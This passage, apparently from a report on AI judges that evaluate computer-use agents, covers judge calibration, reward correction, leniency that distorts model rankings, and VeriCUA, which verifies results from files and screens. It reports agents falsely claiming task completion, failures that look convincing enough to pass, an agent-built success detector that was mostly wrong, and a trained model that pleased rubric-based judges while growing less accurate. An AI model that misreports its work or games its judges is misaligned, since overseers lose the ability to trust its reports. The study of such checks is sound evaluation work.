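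A small calibration set can also give false confidence. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 folders of code used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. A good result on a different benchmark can be just as misleading. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on one benchmark and twentieth on another.

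*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) proposes applying the same idea to rewards. For the judge that passes 96% of good work and 75% of bad, a standard correction would score a pass as (1 − 0.75) ÷ (0.96 − 0.75) = 1.19 and a rejection as −0.75 ÷ 0.21 = −3.57. The average reward would then be 1 for good work and 0 for bad work.

However, the training method in both rubric studies takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward for answers to the same question, and divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. This cancels any fixed correction, so adding one would not change what the model learns. To have an effect, the correction would have to vary between answers to the same question, for example by giving less credit to the kinds of answer that the judge tends to overrate.

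### Whether rankings survive

A lenient judge can still rank two models correctly if it is equally lenient to both. With the judge in the worked example, the pass rate is 0.75 + 0.21 × the true share of good work. A model that succeeds on 60% of tasks would pass 87.6% of the time, and one that succeeds on 50% would pass 85.5%. The ranking is correct, but the difference shrinks from ten points to about two, and detecting it would take about 11 times as many tasks as with a perfect judge.

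A small difference in leniency can reverse the models' ranking. Suppose a third model succeeds only 40% of the time, but its failures look more convincing and 80% of them pass. Its overall pass rate would be 86.4%, which is higher than the pass rate of the model that succeeds half the time.

In Rosset and colleagues' comparison, the GPT-5 agent still ranked above Fara-7B on all three benchmarks, whichever judge did the scoring. But the two agents differed greatly in ability, and the built-in judges' extra leniency favoured the one that was already ahead. Two versions of the same model would be harder to rank, and developers often need that comparison to decide whether a new version is safe to release.

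### Checking records instead of reports

A judge that inspects the results directly needs to trust an agent's report less. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built such a system, described in *VeriCUA*. It works out what the task requires, then looks for evidence in files, in databases and on the screen. If an agent says it saved a note, the system checks whether the file contains the text. The system can use the agent's claim of completion to decide where to look, but not as proof that the task is done.

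They compared it with an ordinary AI judge built on the same model:

| Test | Failures accepted by the ordinary judge | Failures accepted by VeriCUA | Attempts VeriCUA left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 7.7% | 18% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 13.9% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 5.4% | 30% |

VeriCUA rejected about 80% of agents' false reports of completion. Some of its advantage over the ordinary judge comes from counting undecided attempts as rejections. It accepted fewer of the real successes than that judge on OSWorld (71.3% compared with 75.0%) but far more on AndroidWorld (87.9% compared with 69.7%). Better evidence can therefore reduce both false acceptances and false rejections, although people would still need to review the undecided cases.

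A check of this kind itself needs to be reliable. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an agent that built its own success detector and tuned it on 16 attempts. The detector marked 699 later attempts as successful and was wrong about 91% of them.

Many tasks also leave no file against which an assessment could be checked, and a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the better judge, strong AI judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's, while those without the rubric preferred the original's. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate and less concise.
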